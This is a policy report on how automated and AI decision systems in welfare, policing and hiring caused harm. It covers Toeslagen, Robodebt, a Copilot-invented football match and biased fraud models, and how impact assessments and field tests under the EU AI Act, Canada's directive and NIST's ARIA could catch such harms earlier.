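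The parliamentary inquiry also obtained an internal 2016 presentation in which Deloitte, the consultancy that helped build the model, reported that Toeslagen did not retrain the model regularly and that its staff did not understand risk scores. The inquiry could not reconstruct how the model had worked, because the ministry's files did not contain the model, its inputs or the results of its monthly runs. The ministry and the inquiry disagree about whether anyone tested the inputs statistically before using them.

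Toeslagen could have exposed the unequal selection before using the model by running it on old applications and comparing the people it selected with everyone else. Officials made a similar comparison in late 2019 for a related group of high-benefit, high-risk cases. In the highest-risk group, about 82% of families had incomes below €20,000, compared with 7% of the rest, and 21% of applicants lacked Dutch nationality, compared with under 5% of the rest.

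A test of predictive accuracy would have missed the problem, and might have supported keeping nationality as an input while it still helped to predict errors. The ministry admits that it evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the financial yield, but paid too little attention to whom the model selected. Counting the people selected would still not have revealed the lost documents and ruinous repayments. To find those, Toeslagen would have had to follow a sample of correct applications through the whole process and count the families who lost money anyway.

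### Robodebt

Robodebt was a rule-based system that did not learn from data or predict anything, and a clerk could have done its central calculation by hand. It is still relevant to AI because the Australian government let an automated result replace an official's judgement without establishing how often the result was wrong.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had declared. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that this method assumes stable earnings throughout the year. The assumption fails for many people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the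 tax year don't coincide.

Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She is entitled to the full $600 each time. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives an income of $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to $175. The system calculates an overpayment of $425 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in total, although she declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

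The Department of Human Services had compared welfare and tax records for years before Robodebt. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), the department manually reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file for relevant information before deciding whether the person owed anything. Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. Under Robodebt, a mismatch could produce a debt without that review.

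Recipients then had to disprove the debt. They often needed payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand them itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. If recipients did not respond, the government could take their tax refunds and send debt collectors. A student who had lost her payslips could end up repaying the $5,525.

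The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that the scheme might need a change in the law. Only an investigation with access to internal papers could have shown how early officials knew about the legal problem. The royal commission found that the proposal that later went to cabinet was misleading. Individual appeals did not stop the scheme, even when tribunals ruled against averaging. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office as ineffective, in passages reproduced in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

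Robodebt had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government announced only in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Services Australia, the agency now responsible for welfare payments, describes it as a "debt assessment and recovery scheme" that went through several versions, and says the government has accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

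The department could have tested averaging on files its officers had already reviewed by hand. Where an officer had established someone's earnings for each fortnight, the department could have compared the true debt with the debt calculated by averaging. Those files had unusually large discrepancies, so it would also have needed a random sample of other recipients. Even a few hundred cases would probably have exposed such a basic fault.

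Robodebt would have passed a conventional software test, because the program divided and subtracted correctly. If a pilot had measured only the amount of debt raised, each false debt would have improved the result. A more advanced AI wouldn't necessarily have helped, because an annual total doesn't contain the fortnightly earnings, and someone has to get them from the employer, the bank or the recipient. Neither the software test nor the pilot would have settled whether the scheme was lawful, which was a question for lawyers.

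### A football match that never took place

In a more recent British case, police staff passed on a language model's mistake. West Midlands Police recommended giving no tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham in November 2025. The material supporting the recommendation mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. This error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, the assistant that British civil servants had tested a year earlier.

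The chief constable of West Midlands Police, Craig Guildford, repeatedly denied to parliament that the force had used AI, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Commsrisk reports that while he was still denying it, someone else at interviews for an official inquiry described the mistake as "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his account in a letter to MPs on 14 January 2026. The force, or at least its chief, evidently had no reliable way to trace the source of a piece of its intelligence.

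The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, could check the intelligence against other people's accounts. It spoke to Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024, and to the chair of the Birmingham advisory group that considered the fixture's safety. According to Jacques (2026), in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, it concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the recommendation. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. If staff accepted the invented match because it fitted a view they already held, this was close to selective adherence.

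The investigation can't establish how much the invented match contributed to the ban. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, states that the false information led to the ban. The inspectorate's finding suggests a weaker link, because a force already inclined towards a ban might have recommended one without the match. Researchers who count incidents from such databases could easily attribute too much harm to the AI. According to the same entry, the force apologised and suspended the tool.

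A planted-error exercise could have exposed the weakness before the force used Copilot for intelligence. Trainers could have put a nonexistent match into the AI's search results and watched whether anyone looked it up. To test for confirmation bias, they could have made the false match support a ban for half the participants and count against one for the other half. A benchmark of Copilot's factual accuracy might have shown that it sometimes invents events, but not whether police staff would check them. A pilot that measured only time saved would have counted skipped checks as a benefit, because skipping them saves time.

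### Unequal error rates in fraud detection

Journalists lack the legal powers of a public inquiry, but they can sometimes measure errors if they get the data. In October 2021, Lighthouse Reports (2024) asked Sweden's Social Insurance Agency for information about a model that flagged benefit applicants for fraud investigations, and the agency refused. After three years, dozens of information requests and two court cases, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained an unpublished dataset covering thousands of parents who had claimed a benefit for looking after sick children.

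Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* found that, among applicants who had made no mistakes, the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. It also wrongly flagged people with a foreign background, below-median incomes or no degree more often than others. This is better evidence of unfair treatment than differences in overall flagging rates, because none of these applicants should have been flagged. Lighthouse Reports considers the agency's process for checking fairness self-serving and says it allowed broad discrimination. According to Computer Weekly, the agency suspended the model after the data protection authority began intervening in June 2025.

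To find the problem beforehand, the agency could have investigated a random sample of applicants, whatever their scores, and compared how often each group was wrongly flagged. Checking only how often flagged applicants had made mistakes could have missed the problem. In Amsterdam's Smart Check, that measure alone would have hidden the burden on blameless non-Dutch applicants.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published more about its system for flagging requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. A caseworker reviews each flagged claim. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whose claims the model flagged and in the outcomes. The department released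 the analysis only after a freedom of information request.

In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a later assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, DWP weighs such differences against the scale of fraud and the safeguards for claimants, and calls the statistical analysis experimental. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). It took no further action after seeking assurances from the department, which is weaker evidence than an independent check of the files would have been. Such a check would need to establish how often caseworkers clear wrongly flagged claims in each group, and how long those claimants wait for their money.

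## Impact assessments and official testing

The Dutch tax office, the Australian welfare department and West Midlands Police could all have found their problems before anyone was harmed. Governments increasingly ask organisations to look for such problems in advance by writing an impact assessment. The assessment is only a forecast, so an impact study is still needed to measure what happens once people use the system.

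Even a long, careful impact assessment may contain no observations. A school that writes "teachers will check every suggested grade" has made a prediction, which it can test only by checking what teachers do. The prediction is more useful for that test if it specifies an outcome, the people at risk and the amount of harm that would matter. For example, an evaluator could count corrections and find that "teachers will correct at least nine in ten grades that are two points too low" is false, but "staff may rely too much on the system" doesn't specify anything to count.

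Forecasts can also miss how a tool will be used. Chen and Metcalf describe Sepsis Watch, which helps staff at Duke University Hospital spot sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its designers had physicians in mind and did not foresee that nurses and technicians would do most of the work with it. A study that measured only how physicians responded would have missed that work too, so evaluators should watch staff at work as well as measure the outcomes in the forecast.

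### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter rules on "high-risk" systems, including many used in schools, hiring, welfare, policing and courts. Article 27, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess how most of these systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. Companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same.

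The duty has large gaps. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI usually doesn't have to write an assessment, although the law treats hiring software as high-risk. Article 27 also excludes systems that count as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. This exempts much of the diagnostic software that radiologists use.

An assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it may affect and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe the arrangements for human oversight and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. Discrimination should appear under the risks to each group. Staff reliance on the system appears mainly under oversight, where a benefits office could write that a trained official reviews every recommendation. The article doesn't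 require the office to estimate how often that official is likely to catch a mistake.

The organisation sends its results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 doesn't require the organisation to publish the full assessment, although public authorities must generally enter a summary in an EU database. An organisation that decides some of the information is out of date must update it, but the article doesn't require anyone to compare the forecast with what happened.

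Article 14, on human oversight, requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. Laws rarely name automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy, and the physicians in Pakistan still followed planted errors after their training. Suppliers could test whether users catch mistakes, which would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a warning in the manual.

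### The new dates

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as grading or benefits software. For AI in regulated products, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028, and the European Commission may limit it where product law already gives equivalent protection.

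A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. But suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A welfare office could therefore keep using an existing fraud model for more than three years before the law requires an assessment.

The same regulation makes discrimination easier to measure. To compare error rates by ethnicity or disability, an organisation needs data that privacy law normally restricts. The new Article 4a allows organisations that use AI to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must protect the data, delete it afterwards and keep it from other parties, which could make it hard to involve outside researchers. The article doesn't require organisations that use AI to carry out these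 checks.

The regulation also weakens the duty to train staff. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure it was sufficient. Since there is little evidence that training prevents overreliance, this change may matter less than the delay to the other duties.

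The law requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool, to help organisations complete the assessment. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out elements for a model template. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and is written mainly for public authorities. A good template would require a measure and a threshold beside each risk, because many organisations will probably provide only the information the form requires.

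### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required most federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people. Departments publish the results on the government's open data portal. The directive doesn't cover provincial schools, hospitals or courts.

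The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a score. Answers about risk, such as whether a decision is reversible, add points. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Answers about safeguards are scored separately. If a department gets at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score.

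The level determines what the department must do. At Levels III and IV, a human has to make the final decision, while at Levels I and II the software may decide without direct human involvement. A project that scores 56% for risk, for example, is at Level III. If the department describes enough safeguards, even before anyone has measured whether they work, the deduction moves the project to Level II, and a human no longer has to make the final decision.

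The questionnaire does include some useful questions about reliance and discrimination, such as whether staff can override the system, whether the department will log their overrides, and whether it has a documented process for testing data for bias. If a department says it will log overrides, an evaluator could start with those logs. Under the directive, departments must also monitor outcomes and keep the assessment up to date. The department that wants to use the system does most of that work itself, so outsiders rely mainly on publication to check the forecast.

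### The Ada Lovelace Institute's design for the NHS

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, tried to involve outsiders earlier. In 2022 it published an assessment process for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of scans from the National Health Service (NHS). Companies and researchers who wanted to use the data to build or test AI would first have to complete an assessment.

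The applicants would first list the possible benefits and harms of their project in an impact assessment, including the worst outcomes they could imagine. They would then discuss the project with a panel of patients and members of the public, and revise the assessment. A committee would read the assessment when deciding whether to grant access to the data. The NHS would publish it, and the applicants would revisit it as the project changed.

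A committee can refuse access to the data, so the assessment has more force than a form that an organisation writes for itself. Patients may also raise harms that developers overlook, such as what happens to someone whose scan the software wrongly clears. But applicants would write the assessment long before most radiologists saw the product. The panel could ask whether radiologists will rely on the software too much or whether it will serve some patients worse, but it would have no evidence from use, so the hospital that eventually bought the software would have to find out.

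### How good are completed assessments?

No organisation has yet had to comply with Article 27, so nobody can judge how well it works. The early signs are discouraging. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, users and experts, and reports that many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. The interviews are better evidence about what people know than about the documents they will eventually produce.

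New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and publish a summary. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools, and employers have considerable freedom to decide whether their tool counts. That freedom is a weakness in the law, because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored it.

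The audits compare only how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups or gives them high scores, so they don't show whether recruiters correct the tool or add to its bias. They also leave out disability. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a record of workshops held in 2024, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology recalls that when advocates asked why, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

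Assessors will find few good measures ready to use. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and transparency from 257 computing papers. About a quarter assessed how people interact with the system's output, and only 27% came with a criterion for interpreting the result. The researchers found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. The review covers computing research, mostly up to 2023, so it omits much of the evidence from medicine, economics and law.

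Even measures of human behaviour can mislead. Rismani and colleagues list the rate at which people accept AI suggestions as a sign of undue influence, but a high rate may only mean that the AI is usually right.

### Paperwork or a useful record?

Critics fear that impact assessments will become paperwork. An organisation usually writes one after it has decided that it wants the system, so it has a strong incentive to describe the risks as manageable. A regulator with few technical staff can check that the assessment is complete, but not that it is accurate. Cost adds to the problem. At the National Academies workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University said that less rigorous assessments are easier to carry out, while more informative ones tend to cost more. If a law accepts both, most organisations will choose the cheaper kind. ECNL and the Danish Institute evidently share the worry,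 since their guide aims to prevent "formal compliance exercises", according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*.

Supporters reply that even a mediocre assessment creates duties and records. Someone has to name the groups at risk and describe who will oversee the system. If those groups are later harmed, the organisation can't easily say that nobody considered the risk, and investigators can compare the dated assessment with what happened. A dated description of the Dutch childcare benefits model would have helped the parliamentary inquiry, which could not reconstruct how the model had worked.

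The reply is convincing about accountability but less so about prevention. The early written warnings about Robodebt helped the royal commission establish what officials had known, but did not protect the people who received false debts. To prevent harm, someone has to read the record while the system is running and have the power to stop it. FRA therefore asks governments to give oversight authorities enough money, staff and technical support.

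### Official tests with human participants

Some public bodies have started to test AI with people. The US standards institute, NIST, announced its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme (ARIA) in 2024. ARIA examines an application in three ways. Model testing checks whether the application does what its developers say it can. In red teaming, participants try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it in ordinary ways, and assessors examine their conversations with it.

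The pilot used harmless scenarios so that NIST could watch people obtain protected information without putting anyone in danger. In one, an application had to discuss television series without revealing spoilers, which stood in for the information a system should protect. Using all three methods on one application can show whether a weakness that attackers find also affects ordinary users. But none of the pilot's scenarios involved a professional making a decision about another person. To test a benefits tool, NIST would need officials, realistic claims with known correct answers, and a comparison group working without AI.

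The UK AI Security Institute has run larger experiments with members of the public. In a trial of about 2,300 people that it reported in 2025, some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the model GPT-4o. Three-quarters of those later said they had followed its advice, but the conversations brought no lasting improvement in wellbeing compared with a control group. The trial included a comparison and a follow-up weeks later, which most tests of AI models lack. But it relied on people's own reports, and the participants were deciding about their own lives, whereas when a caseworker follows bad advice, someone else suffers the consequences.

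Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA at NIST, has since proposed a broader system of testing. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's immediate output (first-order effects) from the longer-term results of using it (second-order effects). They want randomised field tests with hundreds or thousands of people over several sessions, so that researchers can see how behaviour changes with practice. Organisations would take their questions to testing hubs that bring together universities, companies and civil society.

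This would suit a small town or a single hospital, which couldn't run such a test alone. The paper describes the work as slow and expensive, and notes that no dedicated infrastructure or community existed for it. It doesn't specify who would pay. Semi-controlled tests also can't replace field trials in real workplaces, where a judge may face re-election or a doctor may fear a lawsuit.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation could turn a concern into a measurement in six stages. Evaluators ask the people affected what worries them, design a test, run it, analyse the results, explain them to decision-makers and then keep monitoring. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses.

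Their example is a school where people worry that teachers will defer to a chatbot. The evaluators first define the concern as a change in how teachers review content and make judgements. They then choose behaviour they can observe, such as whether a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against what pupils are supposed to learn. Later they monitor learning and reliance at the pupil, classroom, school and district levels.

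*CIRCLE* usefully ties every number to something a teacher or parent was worried about. But the paper only illustrates its method and doesn't test whether the method leads to better decisions. The evaluator in its example would also need to find out whether the final quiz or grade was right, because a teacher can check a quiz and still miss a mistake.

### From a risk statement to an action

Suppose a group of schools plans to use AI to suggest grades, and its draft assessment includes the risk that "teachers may over-rely on suggested grades, which could disadvantage some pupils." An assessment may list dozens of such risks. At the National Academies workshop, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research suggested ranking them by each event's severity multiplied by its likelihood. Over-reliance on suggested grades deserves a high rank, given the Greek grading experiment.

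The schools could replace the sentence with this entry:

| Part of the entry | What the schools write |
|---|---|
| Risk | Teachers accept grades that are too low, especially for pupils still learning the school's language |
| Outcome | A final grade at least two points below the fair one, on a ten-point scale |
| Comparison | The software hides its suggestion for a random half of the sampled exercises |
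| Measure | The rise in the share of too-low grades when teachers see the suggestion, separately for each group of pupils |
| Threshold | A rise of three percentage points in any group |
| Action | Correct the affected grades, and hide every suggestion until the teacher has entered a grade |
| Responsible person and date | A named deputy head, by the end of the first term |

To establish the fair grade, two experienced teachers mark each exercise without seeing the suggestion or the original grade.

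The threshold is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and no statistical method can supply it. The schools should agree on it with teachers, parents and pupils before they see any results. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University argued at the same workshop that people who know the work should help define success before anyone develops the tool.

The threshold also determines how many exercises the schools need. If 5% of grades are too low without AI, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8% requires about 1,050 exercises with the suggestion and 1,050 without it, for each group of pupils. More are needed if each teacher marks many of the exercises, because one harsh teacher can then affect dozens of them. A single school with 140 of each could reliably detect only a rise of about ten percentage points or more. Pooling its results with other schools would be better than reporting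 that it found no problem.

Suppose the schools collect 1,050 exercises of each kind for both groups and get these results:

| Pupils | Too low, suggestion hidden | Too low, suggestion visible | Rise (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still learning the language | 5.0% | 9.0% | 4.0 points (±2.2) |
| All others | 5.1% | 5.6% | 0.5 points (±1.9) |

The rise for pupils still learning the language is above the threshold, so the deputy head has to act. For the other pupils, even the top of the margin of error, 2.4 points, is below the three-point threshold, so their results alone would not require a change. If pupils still learning the language are a tenth of all pupils, the average rise is less than one point, so an entry that didn't separate the groups would have recorded a success.

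The entry should also cover what happens if a result is unclear, for example a rise of two points with a margin of error of two. The schools could continue the test with more exercises but not extend the software to new classes until the upper end of the range falls below three points.

The schools then have to measure again, because teachers who enter a grade first may resist a harsh suggestion more often but may also resist a correct one that would have fixed their own mistake. If grades are still too low for pupils learning the language, the deputy head should switch off the suggestions for those pupils' work. The impact assessment should give the deputy head that authority in advance.
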